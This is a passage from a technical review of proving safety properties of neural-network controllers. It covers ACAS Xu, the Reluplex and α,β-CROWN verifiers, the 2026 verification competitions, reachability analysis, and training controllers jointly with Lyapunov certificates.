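| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 h |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 h |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 h |
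| 9 | Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 h |
| 10 | Intruder far away, on a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 h |

Nearly all the failures concern property 2, which was itself flawed. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable.

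The ten properties cover only some situations, and each concerns a single advisory. They do not prove that aircraft following the networks' advice stay safely apart, and researchers have since found encounters in which such aircraft come dangerously close.

### Reluplex and the worst case

To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If no such input exists, the property holds. Apart from the ReLUs, the conditions on the input are linear. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such conditions, starts from a wrong guess and repairs one violated condition after another. Reluplex treats ReLUs in the same way. It gives each unit two variables, for the values before and after the ReLU, temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function, and repairs them later. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, only after five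 repairs to the same unit. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues tested both on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and no other solver solved more than two.

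Some networks will probably defeat any method. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for every such network would therefore also solve every satisfiability problem quickly, that is, decide whether some choice of true and false makes a given logical formula true. The connection is easy to see, because one ReLU can represent a clause of a formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

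$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - (1-b) - c\big)$$

is 1 when "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$" is true and 0 when it is false. Further units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Adding up the clauses gives a network whose output can reach the number of clauses only if the formula is satisfiable, so proving a limit on that output amounts to solving the formula. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do this quickly for all formulas. This result concerns the worst case, however, and trained networks are often much easier.

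### From intervals to branch and bound

Today's leading verifiers rely mainly on bounds. The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which starts with the range of each input and computes the range after each operation. For example, let $x$ lie between $-1$ and 1, which for a car at 20 m/s means distances from 43.3 down to 23.3 metres. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ lies between 0 and 2, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ between 0 and 1. Combining the extremes puts $f$ between $-1$ and 2, which gives a braking command between $-6$ and 12 m/s².

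These bounds are sound but much too wide, since the true range of $f$ is 0 to 1. They are too wide because interval arithmetic discards the fact that both units receive the same $x$. An output of 2 would require $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ to be 2 while $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 0, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ reaches 2 only at $x = 1$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 1.

Linear relaxation keeps this information by enclosing each unit between two straight lines, so that the bounds remain formulas in $x$. Suppose the input $z$ of a unit lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l$ is at least zero, the unit is always on, and if $u$ is at most zero, it is always off. In both cases the unit is already linear. If zero lies strictly between $l$ and $u$, Li and colleagues use

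$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

which holds for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ is always on, so it equals $x+1$. The input of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ runs from $-1$ to 1, so this unit lies between $\alpha x$ and $(x+1)/2$. Subtracting gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; 1 + (1-\alpha)x.$$

The lower bound is never less than 0. The upper bound is largest at $x = 1$, where it equals $2 - \alpha$. A slope of 0 therefore gives the range 0 to 2, and a slope of 1 gives the exact range, 0 to 1.

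The best slope depends on the rest of the network. For $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ alone, over the same inputs, a slope of 0 gives the exact upper bound of 0, while a slope of 1 gives an upper bound of 1. In a large network, every uncertain unit has its own slope, and α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, improves these slopes with gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the optimisation early leaves the bound looser but still valid.

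For a network with several layers, the verifier works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the units in the last layer. It replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines, choosing the upper or the lower line according to the sign of the unit's weight, and rewrites the sum in terms of the layer before. When it reaches the inputs, it has one linear function that lies below the network's output everywhere in the region and another that lies above it. The extremes of a linear function over a box are at the corners, so they are easy to compute. The same procedure can compute the limits $l$ and $u$ for units deep inside the network. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training.

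Even with the best slopes, the bounds may be too loose. If $x$ ranges from $-2$ to 1, so that the car at 20 m/s may be up to 53.3 metres away, both units are now uncertain. The tightest linear bounds then put $f$ between $-1/3$ and $4/3$, or the command between $-2$ and 8 m/s². The verifier therefore splits the range in half at $x = -0.5$ and bounds each half separately. On the lower half, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is always off, and $f$ lies between 0 and 0.5. On the upper half, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ is always on, and $f$ lies between 0.5 and 1. Together, these bounds again give the exact range of $f$, from 0 to 1.

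This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier sets aside each piece whose bounds prove the property and cuts the others again, until nothing remains or time runs out. To make this practical, α,β-CROWN often cuts along the input that contributes most to the linear bound, measured by the input's coefficient times the width of its range, and it processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Cutting the input region suits networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu. On larger networks, verifiers tend to split uncertain units into on and off cases, as Reluplex does, and then compute bounds for each case. Because a single counterexample disproves the property, α,β-CROWN runs a quick gradient search for one before computing bounds.

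The pieces of a branch-and-bound proof cover every speed, including those between the points of a test grid, so they cannot miss the spike in the braking policy at 19.2 m/s. Any sound bound for a piece containing 19.2 m/s must include a command of zero, so no sound verifier can prove that the car brakes there. Each further split narrows the range of speeds in which the fault could lie.

### The 2026 competition

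Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, on subjects from image recognition to power grids. Two of the benchmarks involve checking stability and safety certificates for controllers. The organisers ran all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gained none for a timeout, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

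| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers | ACAS Xu solved (of 186) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 183 |
| NNV | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 177 |
| CORA | 1,056 | 878 | 898 | 1 | 184 |
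| SuperSimple (9th) | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 92 |

α,β-CROWN won, as it had a year earlier in the smaller field of seven tools that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked. In 2026 there were thirteen. It solved 94% of the instances in the main track, and nearly all of the 209 that it did not solve involve image networks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

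SuperSimple, a deliberately plain baseline, searches for counterexamples and optimises slopes but never branches, so its results suggest how much branch and bound adds. It proved 54 of the ACAS Xu properties, while the top three tools proved 139.

The ACAS Xu benchmark checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The property holds in 139 of the 186 instances and fails in 47. Property 1 holds for all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex ran out of time. Properties 3 and 4 each fail on three networks, which the 2017 experiments had left out. Reluplex could not settle property 7, but α,β-CROWN showed it to be false by finding a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, so that network can advise a strong turn even when the vertical separation is large. Property 6 took Reluplex 50 hours and Vibecheck 8.4 seconds.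 Part of the speedup comes from running the newer tools on graphics processors, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a factor of more than 20,000.

### Can the proofs be wrong?

A verifier is a program and may contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an early version of a new tool, did so 955 times, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. Invalid counterexamples are easy to catch because anyone can run the network on them.

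A false claim of proof is harder to expose because someone else has to find a counterexample. In a benchmark of small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's results may be correct, but its perfect score is weak evidence of that, because the benchmark's designers removed most instances with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

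The competition therefore includes problems whose answers the designers know in advance. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 100 random logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks using clause units like the one above. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual gradient search. α,β-CROWN made its only mistake on SoundnessBench, and the penalty put it behind Vibecheck on that benchmark even though α,β-CROWN solved six more instances. NeuralSAT made eight mistakes there.

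Rounding causes a subtler problem. In exact arithmetic the braking policy never commands more than 6 m/s², but in double precision the sum $v - 0.6d + 6$ may round upwards, making the command exceed 6 by about $10^{-15}$. An excess this small makes no difference to the brakes, but rounding errors inside a verifier can lead it to accept a false property. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it exceeded $10^{-6}$, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that this did not guarantee soundness.

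An attacker can exploit the gap, as Szász and colleagues did with their rigged networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard efficiently searched for inputs to a trained network that disproved a complete verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. A safety margin meant for ordinary rounding may not cover a network designed to exploit rounding errors, so an authority that receives a network from a supplier has more reason to worry than a manufacturer that trains its own.

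The competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 because of rounding. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a fixed tolerance. If one tool proved that braking never exceeds 6 m/s² and another submitted an input that produces a command of exactly 6 m/s² as a counterexample, both could count as correct. The organisers now run every submitted input in one fixed software environment and check it against the original property. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools for claiming a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference software also rounds.

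Verifiers can be designed to account for rounding errors in their own arithmetic. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound under floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Another approach is to have the verifier produce a proof that can be checked. Omri Isac and colleagues described such a verifier in 2022, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

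The proof that $f$ is at most 1 between $-1$ and 1 can be a single number, the slope $\alpha = 1$. A checker only has to confirm that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ equals $x+1$ on that interval, that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at least $x$, and that $x+1$ minus $x$ is 1. For a branch-and-bound proof, the verifier would record every piece with its slopes, and the checker would confirm that the pieces cover the whole region and recompute the bounds in exact fractions. The checker does no searching, so it can be short enough for people to inspect, and nobody has to trust the verifier, whether a person or a coding agent wrote it. The deployed network still rounds, so the safety margin remains necessary.

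## Proving how the network and the physical system behave together

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, but these properties don't establish whether two aircraft stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022) explain in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that this is because an aircraft needs time to turn, and the network issues new advice every second, which may undo its earlier advice. An engineer therefore has to analyse the networks and the aircraft's motion together.

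### Following a set around the loop

The usual method is reachability analysis, which tracks a whole set of states through the control loop, one sampling interval at a time. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) describes the basic cycle. The engineer starts with a box that contains every possible starting state. A network verifier bounds the commands that the policy can issue from anywhere in the box. A tool for differential equations then computes where the plant can go during the interval if it holds any command within those bounds. The box of states at the end of one interval becomes the starting box for the next. If the computed sets never touch the forbidden region, the system is safe over all the intervals the engineer has analyzed.

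If a car under the two-unit braking policy has a speed between 19 and 20 m/s and a distance between 36 and 37 metres, the policy commands braking between 2.8 and 4.4 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, the basic cycle puts the speed between $19 - 0.44 = 18.56$ and $20 - 0.28 = 19.72$ m/s. The computed range of speeds grows from 1 to 1.16 m/s, but the true range shrinks to 0.96 m/s because the policy makes faster cars brake harder. To reach 18.56 m/s, a car travelling at 19 m/s would have to brake at 4.4 m/s², which the policy commands only at 20 m/s and 36 metres.

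Everett and colleagues avoid this error by keeping the bounds on the command as linear functions of the state, and putting them into the dynamics before looking for the extremes. In this box the policy is exactly linear, $u = v - 0.6d + 6$, so the next speed is

$$v - 0.1u = 0.9v + 0.06d - 0.6,$$

which runs from 18.66 to 19.62 m/s, the true range. In their experiments, linear bounds combined with splitting of the starting set reduced the excess size of the reachable sets by a factor of five, in 1/150 of the time that an earlier method took.

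### The wrapping effect

Boxes can still grow even when each step computes the smallest box possible. For example, a plant might swing back and forth without friction, with position and speed scaled so that its state moves around a circle. If the controller samples it eight times per cycle, the state turns by 45 degrees at each step. Suppose the starting set is a square that reaches from $-1$ to 1 in both directions. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it reaches from $-\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt2$. Each later step turns the previous box and encloses it in a new one that is $\sqrt2$ times as wide. After ten steps the computed box is $(\sqrt2)^{10} = 32$ times as wide as the original, while the true set has turned by 450 degrees and coincides with the starting square.

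Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, observe that this wrapping effect makes the combination of a good network verifier and a good tool for differential equations loose after a few control steps, even if each is tight by itself. For one interval method, Harapanahalli and colleagues prove a bound on the width of the computed box that grows exponentially with time. The bound also depends on how fast the closed loop pulls neighbouring states apart, how wide the starting box is, and how loose the verifier's bounds on the network are.

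### Better shapes and smaller pieces

One remedy is to use a shape that can turn. A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \ldots, g_k$, and contains every point

$$c + a_1 g_1 + \cdots + a_k g_k, \qquad -1 \le a_i \le 1.$$

A program rotates it by rotating the centre and each vector, which introduces no error. The square in the example has two vectors, and after ten steps it is still exactly the right size.

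Nonlinear dynamics also bend sets, but zonotopes have straight edges. If each state $(a, 0)$ moves to $(a, a^2)$, a line segment becomes a curve, and any zonotope that encloses the curve also includes points outside it. Polynomial zonotopes allow products of the coefficients $a_i$, so they represent this curve exactly. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses them for both the network and the plant. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets, which are linear images of regions with flat sides.

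Taylor models instead describe the present state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. In the swinging example, the polynomial is the rotation itself and the interval is zero. Because every later state is expressed in terms of the same starting state, the bound does not add up errors that cannot occur together. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a scheme that alternates between bounding the network and moving a Taylor model through the dynamics. It treats the command as an extra state variable that stays constant between measurements. CROWN-Reach, which extends the α,β-CROWN verifier to control loops, also combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network.

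An older tool, Verisig, treated the network and the plant as a single system. The sigmoid, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, satisfies a quadratic differential equation. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), this allows a program to rewrite a sigmoid network as a system of differential equations and analyze the entire loop with an existing Taylor-model tool. This method doesn't work for ReLU networks.

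Immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, is designed mainly for speed. Its basic method, mixed monotone embedding, keeps only the lower and upper corners of a box and tracks them with a differential equation. For each variable, the equation moves the lower limit at the lowest rate possible on that side of the box, and the upper limit at the highest. One simulation of this system, which has twice as many variables as the original, bounds every run of the original. However, the method re-boxes the set continuously, which loosens the bounds. In the swinging example, the box would grow by a factor of about 2.2 for every 45 degrees, compared with 1.4 if it were re-boxed once per step. Immrax also has a newer method that carries polytopes, shapes with flat sides, along a central trajectory.

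With any of these shapes, engineers can also split the starting set, follow each piece, and take the union of the results. Suppose we cut the square into $k$ strips each way. After ten steps each small box is 32 times its original width, and the union is $1 + 31/k$ times as wide as the true set. Keeping the union within twice the true width requires $k = 31$, or 961 boxes. Cutting each of a drone's twelve state variables into 31 parts would produce almost $10^{18}$ boxes. Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore cut only where and when the boxes are expanding fast, and often reuse the network bounds computed for the larger piece. On one benchmark, their sets were 33% more accurate than those of the best earlier splitting method and took a quarter of the time to compute.

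Zhang and colleagues' tool, DeepNNC, simulates the system from selected starting states instead of moving sets forward in time. It treats the state at a chosen time as a function of the starting state and uses a limit on that function's slope to bound what happens between the selected points. DeepNNC was on average 37 to 768 times faster than three earlier tools. However, it estimates the slope limit from the simulations and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. The estimate could miss a narrow fault between the selected points, like the spike in the braking policy, so DeepNNC's bounds are weaker evidence than bounds computed from the network's weights.

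The latest proposal applies branch and bound to the loop as a whole. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes CLIPPER, which treats all the time steps as one long computation in which copies of the network alternate with the equations of motion. It encloses each nonlinear term in those equations between two planes with adjustable slopes, much as a verifier encloses a ReLU between two lines. Bounds can then pass through the whole computation without enclosing the set of states in a box after every step. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits either the range of a state variable or the on and off cases of a unit. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over existing tools, but they still call scalability the central obstacle because current solvers cannot handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

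### ARCH-COMP 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP comparison, which has had a category for neural controllers since 2019, shows the tools' progress. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same 64-core server. The organisers publish the results without ranking the tools. The table shows how long three of the tools took on selected tasks. "False" means that the tool found a violation, and "not proved" covers both failed attempts and tasks that a team did not enter.

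| Task | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance as the lead car slows | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle: reach a goal | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum: swing up to near vertical | 1 s | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller: stay within limits | 1 s | Not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
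| Airplane: stay within limits | 2 s | False, 6.8 s | False, 6.1 s | False, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor: reach a set altitude | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, standard training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit | 40 s | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 10 s | 227 s, from a smaller starting set | Not proved | Not proved |

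The quadrotor has twelve state variables and must climb to within 6 centimetres of a height of 1 metre. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six variables, which is a trillionth of the volume.

On the navigation task, in which a simulated robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal, the training mattered more than the choice of tool. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, but engineers trained the first on individual states and the second on whole sets of states, so that it would behave similarly across each set. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the first network, and 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second.

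In the docking task, a spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of proving this to the nonlinear specification. Some starting speeds are also very close to the limit. At the nearest starting position, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest starting speed is 0.396 m/s, so an over-approximation of 2% makes the proof fail. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit, and JuliaReach proved that it does when the range of starting velocities is half as wide.

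CartPole has only four state variables, but its controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so a tool has to analyze 500 control steps to cover ten seconds, compared with 50 for the quadrotor proof. CORA succeeded with CartPole only with a starting set shrunk to 40% of its original width in every variable. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the tools' bounds looser.

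Whether a proof succeeds can depend on how often the controller updates its command, as the single pendulum shows. The controller should bring the pendulum to within 1 radian of vertical after half a second and keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. Immrax models the network as acting continuously, and in that model the same network fails because a simulated pendulum starting from one corner of the set of starting states arrives too late. Both results are correct for their own model, so a proof for continuous control can't be assumed to hold for the sampled controller in the machine, or vice versa.

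All these problems are small. The networks have at most about a thousand units, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and 6 outputs, and the proofs cover 0.4 to 40 seconds. The starting sets are also narrow. The cruise-control proof applies to a car travelling at 30 to 30.2 m/s behind one travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s. Covering ordinary motorway driving would take many such proofs, or a much larger starting set that the tools might not handle.

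Progress on these tasks has also slowed. The 2025 round used the same benchmarks and hardware as the 2026 round, with NNV as a fifth tool (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The four tools that returned in 2026 proved and disproved essentially the same instances as in 2025. The main change was speed. A rewrite of JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

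### Working backwards from a collision

ACAS Xu is a harder test than most of these benchmarks because it switches among 45 networks and has to work for every approach angle and a wide range of speeds. Forward analysis would need an enormous number of boxes of starting states. Bak and Tran instead worked backward from the states in which two aircraft are already too close to find which earlier states could have led there.

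A network's input is difficult to work out from its output. When the braking policy commands 6 m/s², for example, the car could be at any speed and distance with $v \ge 0.6d$, so the command gives little information about the car's state. Bak and Tran avoid this problem by adding a step that rounds the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before a network receives them. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advice, so running the network once gives the advice for the whole cell.

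For aircraft at the same altitude, or losing vertical separation at a steady rate, they divided the collision states into small pieces. The equations of motion are linear under a fixed advisory, so for each advisory that could have been in force during the preceding second, they could compute exactly where the aircraft had been one second earlier. They then ran the networks on the grid cells covering those positions and kept only the cells where a network would have given that advisory. They repeated this until no earlier states were left, which proves the piece unreachable, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. In the second case, they had found a complete path from a valid starting point to a collision.

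Bak and Tran assumed conditions that favoured the system, with exact sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, and checked for one only once a second. Even so, with 1.27 million pieces to check, their search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When they replayed these cases on the original networks, without the rounding, the aircraft still collided.

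In one case, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but cannot get out of the way in time. A longer range might prevent this. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of an intruder behind it, but the network turns it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from $-180$ to 180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran think the jump is a likely cause.

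Even a large simulation campaign could easily have missed a whole class of these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, as many as in the earlier certification work. Each batch contained about 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only one collision occurred in every 14 batches, on average, when the aircraft were losing vertical separation. In 150 million runs with the aircraft losing vertical separation, no aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second collided, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. The random encounters covered all operating conditions evenly, so these counts do not give the collision rate in real traffic.

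Bak and Tran also used this method to prove the system safe when the aircraft's own speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million pieces in 32 minutes. The proof covers only the version that rounds its inputs. Relying on it means building the rounding into the aircraft, which in effect turns the network back into a large lookup table, although one that needs little memory.

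Other methods go backwards through the network itself. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish states that may reach a target, under some disturbance, from states that must reach it under every disturbance. To prove that a car avoids an obstacle, one needs all the states from which it may hit the obstacle, so the computed set has to be too large rather than too small. To prove that it reaches a parking space, one needs states from which it must arrive, and here the computed set has to be too small. Their algorithm, FaBRIC, combines backward and forward analysis. If the forward set after five steps lies inside the set that must reach the goal in another five, the ten-step proof is complete, and neither computation has gone through more than five rounds of error. Akinwande and colleagues report that the combination outperforms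 forward analysis alone. (Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an older method, also works backwards, but needs a grid over the whole state space.)

### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers five seconds does not show what happens after that. An engineer can sometimes extend it to all future time by showing that the reachable set ends up inside the starting set, because the same argument then applies again. Over-approximation often prevents this by making the computed set too large to fit inside the starting set.

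*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) takes a safety proof from control theory and requires the network to conform to it. The method, VerSAILLE, starts with a control envelope, a rule that defines which commands are safe in each state without choosing among them. Engineers prove the envelope safe for all time in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with differential equations. The proof rests on an invariant set, a set of states that no permitted command can leave. The only condition on the network is that it must issue a command the envelope permits in every state of the invariant set.

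For the braking car, the invariant set is $d \ge v^2/12$, and a suitable envelope permits any deceleration $u$ between 0 and 6 m/s² that keeps the car in this set until the next measurement. While the car is moving, this means

$$d - v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}u\tau^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(v - u\tau)^2}{12}.$$

With $u = 6$, the difference between the two sides is exactly $d - v^2/12$, so full braking is always permitted. If the network satisfies the inequality everywhere in the set, the car is still in the set at the next measurement, and the argument repeats until the car stops. Proving the condition for a single use of the network therefore covers journeys of any length. The condition rules out a policy that brakes at 5.9 m/s² from 20 m/s at the last possible moment, because after 0.1 seconds the car is 31.36 metres from the obstacle and needs 31.40 metres to stop, even with full braking.

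A property of the network alone can therefore establish safety, provided that it comes from a proof about the whole loop. Here the property contains $v^2$ and $u^2$, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic. It replaces each curved boundary with conservative straight pieces, divides the inputs into regions, and gives each region to an ordinary verifier. The straight pieces can create false counterexamples, which Mosaic eliminates by replacing the network around each counterexample with the linear formula for its pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. It then checks the original curved condition exactly, with only the network's few inputs as unknowns. This makes Mosaic complete as well as sound for ReLU networks.

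Teuber and colleagues tested this on networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advice, using the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X. Each previous advisory has its own network, with 270 ReLU units. The analysis covered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and times from 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. By comparison, the ARCH-COMP benchmark for the same problem starts from a band of altitudes 4 feet wide and lasts ten seconds.

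The network that follows "do not climb" passed in 21 minutes, and the one that follows "do not descend" passed in 17. The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's exact check because the straight-line approximation had produced false counterexamples. The other six networks failed. Mosaic took around four to five and a half hours on a laptop processor to list the regions of unsafe advice for each, which numbered between 5,259 and 49,428. In one example, the advice changes from climb to descend, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for the two networks that had passed. Like Jeannin and colleagues, they left out "clear of conflict" advice.

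A controller trained to steer an airship in gusty wind performed very well on average, but analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

VerSAILLE requires an envelope and an invariant set for the plant, and finding them is as hard as designing a controller with a guarantee. If the envelope is stricter than necessary, it also rejects safe networks. Teuber and colleagues say that the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of neural controllers that stay safe indefinitely. Ordinary training does not optimize a network to stay inside an envelope, so most networks fail the check however good the verifier is.

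## Training a controller together with a proof of stability or safety

For each collision-avoidance network that failed their check, Teuber and colleagues listed the regions where its advice was unsafe. An engineer could add those regions to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the check. Many researchers now use this cycle of training and checking from the start, and write the conditions of the proof into the training objective. They usually also train a second network to serve as the policy's Lyapunov or barrier function.

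Researchers train a controller together with its proof for two main reasons. First, networks that do the same job can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. In the ARCH-COMP navigation task, for example, training on whole sets of states made the network much quicker to verify. Second, a certificate has to suit its controller. If the network is already finished, the verifier must find a function that decreases along all its trajectories, and there may be none of manageable size. Joint training can adjust the controller and the function to each other.

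### A proof for three lines of algebra

The plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ has a single state, which grows by 20% at every step unless the command $u$ pushes it back. The command must stay between $-1$ and 1. Take the policy

$$u = -\mathrm{clip}(x, -1, 1) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

where clip returns $x$ if it lies between the limits and the nearer limit if it does not. As a Lyapunov function, try $V = x^2$.

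If $|x| \le 1$, the next state is $0.2x$, so $V$ falls from $x^2$ to $0.04x^2$. If $x > 1$, the next state is $1.2x - 1$, and $V$ changes by

$$(1.2x-1)^2 - x^2 = (0.2x - 1)(2.2x - 1).$$

The first factor is negative until $x$ reaches 5, and the second is positive for every $x$ above 1. The same holds on the negative side, so $V$ falls for every nonzero $x$ with $|x| < 5$, and every trajectory that starts there approaches zero.

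At $x = 5$ the next state is again 5, so the proof does not extend to that point. From 6 the state moves to 6.2 and keeps growing. The region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system settles at its target, is therefore exactly $|x| < 5$. No other policy with the same limits can enlarge it, because even the strongest command can only keep the state at 5 once it is there.

With more state variables, a program has to do the algebra. Li and colleagues combine the policy, the plant and two copies of $V$ into a single computation of $V(x) - V(f(x,\pi(x)))$, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the result is positive. The expression is zero at the target, so it can't be proved positive there. Such proofs therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the target, and without a further argument they show only that the state reaches that neighbourhood.

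### The counterexample loop

*Neural Lyapunov Control*, by Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), made a simple loop the standard method. A learner adjusts the policy and $V$ on a sample of states, with a penalty wherever $V$ does not fall by at least a small margin $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(V(f(x,\pi(x))) - V(x) + \delta\big).$$

A verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates the certificate's conditions. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and resumes training. If it proves that none exists, the loop ends with a policy and a certificate.

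Suppose that the plant above must settle from anywhere with $|x| \le 4$, and that the first policy pushes with a force of at most 0.5. It passes at the sampled states 1 and 2, which move to 0.7 and 1.9. The verifier returns $x = 3$, which moves to 3.1. Training on that state might raise the limit to 0.7. This is enough at 3, but 4 still moves outward, to 4.1, so it is also added to the training data. Training then raises the limit to 1, and no violation remains.

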